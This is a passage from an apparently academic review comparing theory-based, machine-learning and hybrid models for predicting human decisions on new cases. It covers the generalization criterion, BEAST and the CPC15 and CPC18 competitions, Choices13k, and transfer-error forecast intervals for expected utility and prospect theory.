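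The example only weakly supports the claim that theory-free predictors fail on new cases (premise 2). The logistic curve did better because, unlike the cubic, it keeps purchase rates between 0% and 100% and makes them rise with utility, as real rates do. Neither constraint depends on much theory of how shoppers decide. The logistic curve is itself a standard statistical tool, and a researcher could impose the same two constraints on a far more flexible model.

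### Risky choices with larger stakes

In the second example, people choose between two actions, each of which wins or loses money depending on which of two events occurs. Busemeyer and Townsend gave students 29 such problems in a 1993 study. Busemeyer and Wang fitted a version of decision field theory, a psychological theory of choice under uncertainty, to the students' answers and used it to generate 55 artificial datasets with 2,000 choices per problem. They then used these artificial choices to calibrate models on the 17 problems with small to medium payoffs and test them on the 12 with large ones.

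Two of the competing models predict choices from d, the difference in expected utility between the actions. They set the probability of choosing the first action at 1/(1 + e^(−d)). One has a single adjustable number, and the other has six, which it uses to transform the utilities and probabilities nonlinearly. The principled model has two adjustable numbers and replaces d with d/v, where v rises with the variance of the payoff difference. This assumes that people find it harder to tell which action is better when the outcomes vary widely.

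The two formulas can give similar answers at small stakes, but larger payoffs separate the models well. If d = 2 and v = 2, the first formula gives 88% and the second 73%. If utility is proportional to money and v is proportional to the variance, multiplying all payoffs by ten raises d to 20 and v to 200. The first formula then gives almost 100% and the second about 52%.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | AIC, 17 calibration problems | G², 12 new problems |
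| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Flexible | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Principled | 2 | 177 | 272 |

Lower values are better in both columns. The flexible model had the best AIC on the calibration problems but was by far the worst on the new ones, behind even the one-number model. The principled model had the best score on the new problems, although its assumption that utility is proportional to money was wrong.

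This win was partly built into the example, because the process that generated the data also divides by a variance, and only one of the competing models does. The example shows that the criterion can identify a correct principle even when the model containing it has other mistakes. Because the choices were artificial, the example can't show whether real people follow that principle.

### Eight learning models and three tests

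*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) applied the criterion to real people playing two card games, the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks. In both, a player repeatedly draws from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks* (Dai, Kerestes and colleagues, 2015) describes how the payoffs differ. In the Iowa task, one losing deck and one profitable deck both win on nine cards out of ten. In the Soochow task, both losing decks win on four cards out of five, while both profitable decks lose on four out of five. A player who picks the decks that win most often will therefore do badly in the Soochow task.

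Ahn and colleagues built eight models by combining two ways of valuing an outcome, two learning rules and two choice rules. The learning rules differ in how they change E, the value that a player expects from a deck, after a card worth u:

- Delta rule: the chosen deck's E becomes E + A(u − E), and the other decks keep theirs.
- Decay rule: every deck's E shrinks to A × E, and the chosen deck also gains u.

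If a player expects 10 from a deck and draws a card worth 5, the delta rule with A = 0.1 lowers her expectation to 9.5. The decay rule with A = 0.9 raises it from 10 to 14, so even a disappointing card can make a deck more attractive.

The first of the three tests measured how well each model fitted choices in one task. The second used the parameter values fitted to each player in one task to predict her next choice in the other, given her choices so far. The third used the same values to predict her whole sequence of choices in the other task. Models that valued outcomes as prospect theory does, with losses and gains weighted differently, generalized to the new task, but no learning rule was best on every test. Ahn, Vasilev and colleagues (2014) report in *Decision-making in stimulant and opiate addicts in protracted abstinence* that, in the 2008 study, the decay rule gave better fits and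 the delta rule gave better simulations of whole sequences.

A likely reason is that a model predicting one choice at a time uses the player's real earlier choices. If she keeps returning to one deck, the decay rule raises that deck's value, so the model predicts that she will return again. A model that must produce the whole sequence uses its own earlier choices instead, so its errors can accumulate.

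Later papers disagree about which model the 2008 study favoured. Dai and colleagues say it favoured a model with the decay rule, but Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers (2013), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task*, report that it recommended the delta rule. They suggest that such comparisons conflict because healthy players in the 2008 study preferred the profitable decks, while those in two other studies preferred the decks with infrequent losses.

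The 2014 study found a similar split among 129 people in Bulgaria, most of them former heroin or amphetamine users. A model that included a tendency to repeat or abandon the last choice fitted best, but two models without it simulated the players' choices better. Which result matters depends on how the model will be used. A system that receives each of a person's choices before predicting the next could use the model with the best short-term record, whereas someone forecasting months of behaviour under a new policy needs the model that predicts well without being given new choices along the way.

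### Whether the numbers stay the same

The criterion assumes parameter invariance: the parameter values fitted on X₁ still hold on X₂. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2008) tested whether a person's parameter values stay the same across tasks. According to the summary in *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013), one popular model's parameters for loss aversion and learning speed were stable.

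Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, found much less stability. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted a model to each task. The learning rate after a reward, which is the fraction of the gap between an expectation and the latest outcome that the expectation moves, averaged 0.22 in a task with fixed but unreliable rewards, 0.77 in a task where the rewarded box switched without warning, and 0.07 in a task with fully reliable feedback. People's learning rates in one task did not predict their rates in another, though the randomness of their choices partly carried over.

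Fast learning makes sense when rewards change often, so a learning rate may describe a person's response to a task more than a fixed trait. A model could allow for this by making the learning rate depend on how often rewards change. Busemeyer and Wang also permit a weaker test, in which the researcher estimates some new parameters on X₂ but must allow every model the same number of them.

Researchers can also apply the strict test to theory-free predictors. They fix a neural network's millions of parameters after calibration, just as they fix the two parameters of a logistic curve, and compare the predictions. Calculating g does not require the parameters to describe anything in a person. Researchers cannot test a model that needs a separate parameter for every condition, because it has no parameter value for a new one.

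### Who chooses the new design

In the shopping example, the cubic would have predicted better than the logistic curve if Busemeyer and Wang had calibrated on every second level up to 3.50 and tested on the levels in between, because the cubic follows the true curve more closely throughout that range. Both designs meet the formal requirements, so a researcher who favours the logistic curve can place X₂ where she expects the cubic to fail.

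Busemeyer and Wang mention random splits, but expect a skilled researcher's split to be more informative. That is probably true, since random splits mostly produce test cases that fall between the cases used to fit the models, but the result then depends on the researcher's judgment. Prediction competitions reduce this problem by having different people choose the test and enter the models. Testing on a single new design also shows little about how much the result would vary across other designs. Forecast intervals for transfer error estimate that variation.

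The best choice of X₂ depends on how the model will be used. *General Social Agents* gives an example with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. The paper selects instructions for a language model on a $20 game and checks them on a $5 game. "Give $10" and "give half" lead to the same choice in the $20 game, but only "give half" can be followed in the $5 game. This check removes instructions that depend on the size of the sum, but not ones that would fail if the other player could refuse the offer.

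### When the model itself is wrong

A prediction can fail on X₂ for at least two reasons. People's numbers may have changed between the designs, or the model may be misspecified, meaning that its form is wrong. Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, compare generalization tests with joint fitting, in which a researcher fits one set of numbers to all conditions together and checks whether a freer model fits better. They think generalization tests can be the stronger of the two because they can expose misspecification as well as changes in people's numbers.

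The drawback is that the researcher may not know what to fix. Reviewers of *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* asked whether misspecification could explain the unstable learning rates, and Eckstein and colleagues accept that it could. People tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome, and a model that omits this habit can give a biased learning rate. Two of their three models omitted it, and the third included only the most recent choice.

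The researcher can refit the model's parameters on X₂. If the refitted model still predicts badly, its form is probably wrong. A good fit is harder to interpret, because the new learning rate may be compensating for the habit the model leaves out.

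## Machine learning and behavioral theory on new gambles

Researchers have compared theories with machine learning methods most thoroughly on choices between gambles, because they can generate new problems at will and count how many people choose each option. One problem offers 30 shekels for certain or a coin flip that wins 50 shekels or loses 1. The flip is worth 24.5 shekels on average. *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, by Erev, Ert and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Israeli students chose the flip 23% of the time before seeing any outcomes. A predictor has to produce that percentage from the description of the two options.

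### How BEAST predicts a choice

BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) is a theory-based model that Erev, Ert and Plonsky built to account for 14 known oddities of choice under risk and uncertainty, using one set of adjustable numbers. Prospect theory originally addressed four. In prospect theory, a person weighs distorted payoffs by distorted probabilities. In BEAST, she starts from the true average payoff of each option and adds the average of a few outcomes that she imagines. She chooses option A over option B if

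[EV_A − EV_B] + [ST_A − ST_B] + e > 0.

EV is an option's average payoff, or her best estimate of it if the probabilities are hidden. ST is the average of the outcomes she imagines for that option, and e is a random error. People differ in how many outcomes they imagine, from one to three, and each imagined outcome comes from one of four "sampling tools". For the coin flip, the tools work like this:

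| Sampling tool | How it draws an outcome | Sure option | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | With the stated probabilities | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Uniform | As if all outcomes were equally likely | 30 | 50 or −1 |
| Contingent pessimism | Takes the worst outcome | 30 | −1 |
| Sign | Like unbiased, but every gain counts as +51 and every loss as −51 | 51 | 51 or −51 |

The 51 in the last row is the distance between the best and worst payoffs in the problem.

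In an example from Erev and colleagues, a person imagines three outcomes for the flip, 50, 50 and −1, which average 33. The sure option gives 30 each time, and her random error is −2. The sum is (30 − 24.5) + (30 − 33) − 2 = 0.5, which is just above zero, so she takes the sure 30.

BEAST turns such choices into a percentage by simulating many people. One simulated person might imagine a single outcome, use each tool a quarter of the time and make no random error. She chooses the flip only when the unbiased or uniform tool produces 50, which happens 25% of the time. The rate falls to 12.5% with two imagined outcomes and to about 5% with three. Random error and differences in how often people use each tool change these rates, and the model's prediction is the average over all the simulated people.

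Pessimism is contingent because it applies only if the best possible payoff is positive and the two options' worst payoffs are not too similar. Otherwise, the tool works like the uniform one. In one problem, people chose a 1% chance of 100 shekels (and otherwise nothing) over a sure shekel 47% of the time. When the experimenters added one shekel to every payoff, the share rose to 55%. The two options' worst payoffs were then 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, which is similar enough that BEAST no longer applies pessimism.

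The mix of tools also changes with experience. After five choices in each problem, the students began to see what both options had paid. BEAST then shifts towards the unbiased tool, which now draws from remembered outcomes. A 1% prize comes up in half of uniform draws but only 1% of unbiased draws, so the model predicts that long shots will become less appealing. The students' rate of choosing the long shot did fall, from 55% to 42% by the end.

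The evidence that people choose this way is weak, though BEAST sounds like a simulator. The students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% with it, while BEAST predicts less than 65%. Erev and colleagues note that they could raise the predicted rate, without changing the predicted averages, by changing when each simulated person makes her random draws. As with Hoffman's judges, then, accurate predictions of the averages don't establish how people choose.

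### The 2015 competition

BEAST has complicated rules, and its inventors worried that they had merely fitted their own data, so in 2015 they organized a choice prediction competition, CPC15. They published the results of 90 problems, 30 chosen to reproduce the 14 oddities and 60 generated at random, along with BEAST itself as a baseline. Entrants had to submit a working program before they saw the 60 new test problems, which came from the same random generator.

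Twenty-five teams entered, and the top 12 entries were all variants of BEAST. The winner added the assumptions that people dislike complicated options whose payoffs vary widely and like complicated options whose payoffs vary little. Seven entries relied on machine learning or similar statistical methods, including the bottom four.

Erev and colleagues then tested one reason for this. They trained a random forest on the 90 published problems, giving it only the numbers that define each problem, and it predicted so badly it would have finished last. When they gave the same algorithm 13 features based on BEAST's ingredients, such as how often one option pays more than the other, its error matched BEAST's. The algorithm had been unable to learn these features from the 90 problems on its own.

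To make the scores easier to interpret, Erev and colleagues convert them into an equivalent number of observations (ENO). Suppose a researcher has no model, but can ask n people to make each choice and use their average to predict the next person's choices. The ENO of a model is the n at which this average becomes as accurate as the model. If S² is the variance between people on a typical problem and M is the model's mean squared error (MSE) against the true population rate, then

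ENO = S²/M,

because the average of n people has an expected squared error of S²/n. With S² = 0.16, a model that typically misses by 10 percentage points has an ENO of 16, and one that misses by 5 points has an ENO of 64. BEAST scored about 12 and the winning variant 13.5. For a problem that nobody has yet faced, this saves the cost of a small pilot study, but a researcher who can recruit thirty people should trust them over the model.

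### The 2018 competition

The next competition, CPC18, had a larger training set of 210 problems and explicitly invited machine learning. According to Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, the organizers took the precaution of drawing the 60 test problems and collecting the answers several months after announcing the competition. They revealed the problems only after the deadline for submitting code. Forty-six teams registered, and the organizers received 20 models by the deadline, seven of them hybrids.

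A hybrid called BEAST-GB won. It uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are the numbers that define the problem, four "naive" features such as the difference in average payoff, twelve features based on BEAST's psychological assumptions, and BEAST's own prediction. In their first account of the competition, from 2019, the organizers reported that the winner's ENO was about 24 and that the only entry without any behavioral theory came 16th.

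The best purely behavioural entry, another modified BEAST, came a close second, with an MSE of 0.00589 compared with 0.00569 for the hybrid. When Plonsky and colleagues drew 10,000 new sets of 60 problems from the test set, with replacement, it beat the hybrid in about 40% of them. CPC18 is therefore good evidence that BEAST's ideas help predict choices, but weak evidence that adding machine learning improves on the best version of the theory.

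Plonsky and colleagues also measured completeness, which places a model on a scale from random guessing (0%) to the noise ceiling (100%). The noise ceiling is the best any model could do given how much people's answers vary by chance. BEAST-GB scored 92.6%. Removing BEAST's prediction from its inputs more than doubled its error and lowered its completeness to 82.8%. Removing the twelve psychological features raised the error by 18%, and removing the naive features made very little difference.

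Some theories helped more than others. For the choices people made before feedback, Plonsky and colleagues gave the learning method the numbers defining each problem and the prediction of a single theory. It reached 90% completeness with BEAST and 67% with the next best theory, a version of prospect theory. They suspect that BEAST does better because its inventors designed it to predict a wide range of problems, while most theories of choice grew out of a few problems chosen to show where the rational model fails. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that the improvement depended on the kind of theory used.

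All these scores concern the average choice of a group. A second contest within CPC18 asked for predictions about 30 particular people on five problems each. Entrants could see how each person had chosen on 25 other problems and how other people had chosen on those five. None of the 12 submissions beat a baseline that predicted each person would do what the average person did. The organizers had also found this baseline hard to beat, after trying many methods of their own, including ones based on BEAST. A model can thus predict a population well on new gambles but add almost nothing about the individual, which matters if the purpose is to learn what a given person wants.

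### What more data can replace

The competitions gave learning methods very little data. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, by Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), argued for more data using Choices13k, a set of about 13,000 problems. Online workers each answered 20 problems, and about 16 people answered each one. The researchers excluded problems with hidden probabilities or no feedback, which left 9,831.

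They compared neural networks that differed in how much theory constrained them. One, a network version of prospect theory, had to value each gamble separately by transforming its payoffs and probabilities, but it could learn any shape for the transformations. The least constrained network, which they called context-dependent, received all the information about both gambles and could combine it in any way, so the value of a payoff in one gamble could depend on the other gamble. This network predicted best when it had enough training problems, but networks with more theory built in learned more from fewer examples.

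*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for games of strategy. A deep neural network trained on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) objected that part of the networks' success on gambles reflects the dataset. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, they trained models on one collection of choices and tested them on others. Some problems in Choices13k contain a dominated gamble, which no sensible person should prefer because the other gamble offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. On these problems, the online workers' choices were closer to fifty-fifty than those of laboratory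 participants. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the workers were choosing more randomly. When they added a model of this randomness to a network trained on laboratory data, the combined model predicted Choices13k better than every other model except those trained on Choices13k itself.

If they are right, some of what the unconstrained network learned was how carelessly people click in an online study. This improves predictions for the next 1,000 problems from the same study but worsens them for a study with attentive participants. That is a concept shift, since the two groups of participants respond differently to the same gamble. Peterson and colleagues' held-out tests could not detect this shift because the test answers came from the same pool of workers.

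### Training a network on a theory first

The five researchers who entered BEAST-GB also tried a way to combine theory and learning without designing features by hand. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argue that machine learning had brought only small gains in this field because human data are scarce and noisy, whereas a theory can answer as many questions as anyone cares to ask it. They proceeded in three steps:

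1. Generate new problems, about 100,000 in the style of CPC15 and 85,000 in the style of CPC18, and compute BEAST's prediction for each.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce those predictions from the raw description of a problem.
3. Continue training on the small set of real human choices, changing the network's weights in very small steps.

After step 2, the network imitates BEAST. Step 3 adjusts it where people's choices differ from BEAST's predictions. This step used a learning rate a thousandth of the original, so that a few hundred human data points could not erase what the network had learned. Bourgin and colleagues call the result a cognitive model prior because the theory supplies the network's starting assumptions, much as a prior does in statistics.

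Pretraining should help in cases like the accident with fifty victims, where the ten fines did not determine the prediction, because it replaces each method's own inductive bias with the theory's. Where the human data do not constrain the network, it predicts roughly what BEAST would, which is an advantage to the extent that BEAST is accurate in those cases.

Bourgin and colleagues report that a network given no features designed by psychologists had much lower errors than any earlier model on the test problems of both competitions. Ordinary learning methods given the same raw descriptions did badly. Pretraining also reduced error on the set of 13,000 problems, even though this set provides far more human data. The competition results deserve some caution because the test answers were already public. Plonsky and colleagues warn that researchers who reuse a test set can end up choosing models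 that happen to suit it, which CPC18's entrants had no chance to do.

### BEAST-GB with abundant data

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the CPC18 work, reports that BEAST-GB also predicts more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. In the 2024 version, BEAST-GB reached 96.2% completeness on Choices13k. When trained on only 176 problems, 2% of the available training problems, it was slightly more accurate than the context-dependent network trained on about 9,000.

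Plonsky and colleagues conclude that even this much data cannot replace theory. Their own comparisons support a weaker claim. These are the errors after training on all the available problems:

| Model | MSE on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0113 |
| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction or the psychological features | 0.00915 |
| BEAST-GB without the psychological features | 0.00877 |
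| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction | 0.00856 |
| BEAST-GB | 0.00842 |

The version in the second row uses only the problem's description and the naive features, with nothing from BEAST, yet it beats the network comfortably. About three quarters of BEAST-GB's lead over the network therefore does not come from BEAST. It could come from gradient boosting, which may suit this kind of data better than a neural network does, or from the naive features, which save the algorithm from having to learn that average payoffs matter. Adding the BEAST-derived inputs lowers the error by a further 8%, a real but small gain. BEAST's prediction by itself now hardly matters, whereas with 210 problems, removing it doubled the error.

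So the value of the theory depended heavily on the amount of data, which fits a moderate reading of premise 2. If the data are dense enough, a general-purpose method can recover most of what a good theory would supply. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a new incentive scheme can usually pilot only a handful of versions, so the relevant results for her are those with few choice problems.

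### When BEAST itself predicts badly

BEAST did well on both datasets, so its success could explain the hybrid model's success. Plonsky and colleagues therefore turned to HAB22, a collection of 15 experiments from seven papers. The gambles have at most two outcomes, people choose once and get no feedback, and in many problems one option has a far higher average payoff than the other.

The original BEAST failed on HAB22, where its completeness was 36%, compared with 88.9% on CPC18 and 65.8% on Choices13k. Its parameters were still fixed at the values that fitted the first 90 problems. BEAST gives a large weight to average payoffs, but people in many of the HAB22 experiments gave them little attention. The best of 53 other behavioural models, a version of prospect theory fitted to HAB22, reached 93.8%.

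BEAST-GB, trained on HAB22 but still using the original BEAST's prediction as an input, reached 94.8%. BEAST's predictions were inaccurate but still useful, because they ranked the problems in roughly the right order (the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.82) and the learning method could correct the scale. This is the study's best evidence for hybrids. However, BEAST-GB led prospect theory by only one percentage point, and the correction required choices from the new experiments.

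In a harder test that withheld those choices, Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 experiments and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for each experiment. Completeness averaged 85.3%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so the model did noticeably worse on some experiments than on others.

Some problems appeared in more than one experiment. For these, a researcher could predict choices without a model by assuming that people in the new experiment will choose as people did in the old one. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than that method's, and none of the 53 behavioural models beat the method. BEAST-GB probably did better because a single experiment gives a noisy measure of how people respond to a problem, while a model that has learned from many similar problems averages out some of the noise.

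This shows that the hybrid had learned more than the quirks of particular groups of participants, but it is weaker evidence about new problems. Of the 1,565 problems in the collection, counting repeats across experiments, 762 also appear in at least one other experiment. For almost half of its predictions, the hybrid had been trained on another group's answers to the same problem. Its completeness on those problems was 91.6%, so it was presumably below the overall 85.3% on problems that were not in its training data.

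### How new the new gambles were

In CPC15 and CPC18, the "new" gambles were further draws from the program that had generated most of the training problems. The program drew one option's average payoff from between −10 and 30, set the other option's average fairly close to it, picked probabilities from a fixed list, and rejected any problem with a payoff below −50 or above 256. The participants in the training and test sets came from the same two universities. Choices13k used the 2015 version of the program with a different group of people. Erev and colleagues describe CPC15 as an application of the generalization criterion, but its test problems came from the same design as two thirds of the problems used for fitting, so it is closer to an unusually strict cross-validation.

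These gambles count as new cases inside the familiar range on the earlier list of kinds of novelty. Good evidence shows that theory-based models and hybrids predict them well from a few hundred examples, and that theory-free networks come close with thousands. Neither result bears much on premise 2, which concerns cases that past data don't cover, such as a gamble for a year's salary or one whose prize arrives in ten years. BEAST's result on HAB22 comes closest to testing such a case. With its parameters fixed, BEAST failed, falling to 36%, even though it is based on theory.

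## Carrying a fitted model to other people and other lotteries

BEAST's failure on HAB22 came from a single transfer, and a different pair of experiments might have given a better or worse result. Andrews and colleagues measured how much such results vary for lotteries. They fitted each model to one group of people, tested it on every other group, and repeated this for 44 groups.

### Measuring a transfer

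Suppose a firm asks people in Illinois how much they would pay for certain lotteries. It fits a model to their answers and uses it to predict what people in California would pay for other lotteries. The transfer error is the fitted model's average loss on the Californian data:

e(f, S) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f is the rule fitted in Illinois, S is the set of m Californian cases x with their answers y, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Andrews and colleagues use squared error and report the square root of the average, so their transfer errors are in dollars.

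A transfer error of $6 could mean that the model carries over badly or that Californians are hard to predict. Two ratios help to tell these apart:

- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the error the same model would have had if the firm had fitted it in California.
- Transfer shortfall is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the competing models would have had if fitted there.

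If the firm's model would have missed by $4 after refitting and the best competitor by $3, the deterioration is 1.5 and the shortfall is 2. Both ratios are somewhat biased against flexible methods, because the refitted error is measured on the data used for refitting, where a flexible method can make it very small. The raw transfer error does not have this problem.

### From observed transfers to a forecast

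With 44 groups, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to fit a model on one group and test it on another. The analyst computes the error for each and sets aside the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The remaining range is a forecast interval for the error when transferring a model to an unstudied 45th group, and it contains that error with a probability of at least 86%.

This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new group is not special. The groups may differ from one another by any amount, but the analyst must have no advance reason to expect the new one to differ from the rest in a particular way. With a 45th group there would be 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible transfers, and if no group is special, the one that the researcher makes is equally likely to be any of them. The analyst has observed 1,892, of which 90% lie inside the interval. Even if the other 88 all lie outside it, the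 share inside is 0.9 × 1,892/1,980, or 86%. In general the guarantee is

(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of observed domains, r is the number used for fitting, and τ is the upper percentile (0.95 here).

Exchangeability holds if the researcher selects the target domain at random, as Wu notes in *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), which includes a later version of the study. The assumption fails if behaviour follows a trend over time, or if experimenters choose sites where they expect large effects. An analyst who knows how the target domain is likely to differ can give more weight to the observed domains that resemble it. If she knows only that the correct weights lie between 1/Γ and Γ, she must assume the worst case within those limits. This widens the interval and weakens the guarantee to 81% for Γ = 2 and 56% for Γ = 5.

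### Two theories of what a lottery is worth

In each group, people stated the certainty equivalent of various lotteries, meaning the sure payment they would find as good. A lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise. Expected utility theory predicts the certainty equivalent

v⁻¹(p·v(z₁) + (1 − p)·v(z₂)), with v(z) = (z^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) for gains.

The analyst fits only η, which measures dislike of risk. The formula is Liang's earlier one with α = 1 − η. At η = 1, v(z) is ln z, and v treats losses and gains symmetrically.

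Cumulative prospect theory replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p):

v⁻¹(w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂)), with w(p) = δp^γ/(δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

This theory has four parameters to fit. Two of them, α and β, set the value function v(z), which is z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses. The other two, γ and δ, set the probability weights. A γ below 1 means people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, while δ raises or lowers all the weights together.

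A 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing is worth $10 on average. Expected utility with η = 0.2 gives a certainty equivalent of (0.1 × 100^0.8)^1.25, or $5.62. Prospect theory with α = 0.8, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 gives the 10% chance a weight w(0.1) of 0.25, so the certainty equivalent is (0.25 × 100^0.8)^1.25, or $17.68. The two calculations value money the same way and differ only in how they treat the probability. Expected utility cannot give more than $10 here for any η of zero or above, so it cannot describe someone who pays more for a small chance of a prize than that chance is worth on average.

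Both formulas accept any prizes and probabilities, so once fitted on one set of lotteries, they can make predictions for any other lottery. Andrews and colleagues compared them with two theory-free methods, a random forest and a kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a lottery x with a weighted sum, Σ wᵢκ(x, xᵢ), over the lotteries xᵢ in the data. The similarity κ is 1 for identical lotteries and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, so the predictions fall to zero far from the data. A random forest's predictions level off there instead, like the tree's prediction of a $60,000 fine for fifty victims.

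### The reversal across 44 groups

The data came from 14 papers. One of them, by l'Haridon and Vieider, supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country. Group sizes ranged from 72 to 8,906 answers.

When the training and test answers came from the same group, both theory-free methods had lower error than either theory in 38 of the 44 groups, though by a small margin. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

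Across groups the order reversed. These are the 86% forecast intervals:

| Method | Transfer error | Transfer shortfall | Transfer deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

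The lower ends are nearly the same, but the upper ends for the theory-free methods are about twice as high in dollars. Simpler versions of prospect theory, with one to three fitted parameters, had upper ends between $15.83 and $17.19, so the result does not depend on the exact formula.

The forest had a lower transfer error than prospect theory in about 35% of the transfers, and in many others the two were close. But the forest's error was sometimes several times as large as prospect theory's, and in one transfer almost 33 times, while prospect theory was rarely much worse than the forest. The two therefore differ little in the typical case, but prospect theory is the better choice for a user who needs to avoid large errors.

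The theories had some very large errors too. In its worst transfer, prospect theory's error was about $28,000, compared with about $42,500 for the forest. Refitting would have reduced the forest's error by up to 97%, but expected utility's by at most 43%.

The comparison also holds fairly well without the assumption of exchangeability. Under any weighting of the 44 groups, the 95th percentile of prospect theory's shortfall is no higher than the forest's, and the same is true of deterioration. For raw transfer error, this is true only at percentiles starting slightly above the 95th.

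### New people or new lotteries

One possible explanation is that flexible methods overfit, learning quirks of one group that other groups lack. Andrews and colleagues mention a study of neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents, where houses with numbers ending in 4 sold at a 2.2% discount. If one group of participants disliked prizes ending in 4, a forest could learn this and wrongly predict the same dislike in a group that didn't share it. The theories couldn't make this error because they have no parameter for a prize's last digit.

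If overfitting were the main cause, the forest should also do badly when only the people change. The groups from 30 countries allow a test, because 29 of them priced the same 28 lotteries and the last priced 24 of those. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on these groups alone, the methods had indistinguishable intervals for transfer error.

They then changed only the lotteries. They pooled the answers from all countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a domain, so a model fitted on one lottery had to predict the price of another. The theories now did much better than the forest, by a wider margin than in the main analysis. A forest trained on a single lottery can only predict one number, so it was bound to do worse in this test. But the theories still did better when the researchers trained the models on three or five lotteries.

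A small example from the paper explains the pattern. One group values a coin flip for $10 or nothing at $3, and a second group values the same flip at $4. A third group has a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise gets $10, and it values this lottery at $11. An analyst has data only from the first group. Expected utility fits the $3 with η ≈ 0.42 (the paper prints 0.64, which does not match its own formula), and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for everything. Both miss the second group's answer by $1. For the third group, expected utility predicts $10.87 and the tree predicts $3.

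The forest's weakness is covariate shift. A theory has no particular advantage under concept shift, because its numbers were fitted to the old group's attitudes. The 30-country test is only moderate evidence on this point, since one research team ran all 30 experiments and the groups' answers may not have differed much.

Andrews and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's using only facts about the lotteries, such as the average prize. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the same ratio. The most useful predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities changed. After training on one of these groups, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times after training on any other group. Those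 three groups accounted for 7% of the transfers but about two fifths of the forest's average excess error.

### More varied data and other methods

Economists often borrow an estimate from one earlier study, so training on a single group is common in their field, but it is the hardest setting for a method that relies on data. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups at a time, the forest's interval shrank considerably, and the theories still did better but by a smaller margin. Likewise, in the results on new gambles, theory added most when data were scarce. A researcher with data from many sources will therefore probably gain less from theory than the table suggests.

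The mix of groups has the opposite effect. Of the 1,892 transfers, 870 were between two of the 30 countries, where the lotteries were almost identical. This similarity probably explains why the forest and prospect theory so often had similar errors. The theories also transferred better when the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as one domain.

The choice of theory-free methods limits the result more seriously. The study used two standard tools with default settings, and neither can continue a trend beyond its data. A method that extends trends, like the straight line in the fines example, might have transferred better, or much worse, as the cubic did. The two methods tested extrapolated badly between lotteries, which supports premise 2 for them but doesn't test it for other methods.

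It also left out hybrids, and Wu still leaves them to future work. The nearest evidence on gambles is BEAST-GB, which predicted held-out experiments fairly well, although many of the problems in those experiments also appeared in its training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* reports that the kind of pretraining Bourgin and colleagues used for BEAST also worked for option pricing. The combined model did substantially better than either the theory or a purely data-driven method, but it predicts market prices rather than one person's judgments.

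### Parameters taken from earlier studies

A theory can also draw on a whole literature instead of one group. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took the range of parameter values that a meta-analysis of earlier studies supports, drew values from it at random, and predicted certainty equivalents in an experiment by Bruhin and colleagues without any refitting. For lotteries over gains, the share of each theory's fitted completeness that survived was:

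- 85% for expected utility
- 66% for prospect theory
- 3% for disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes

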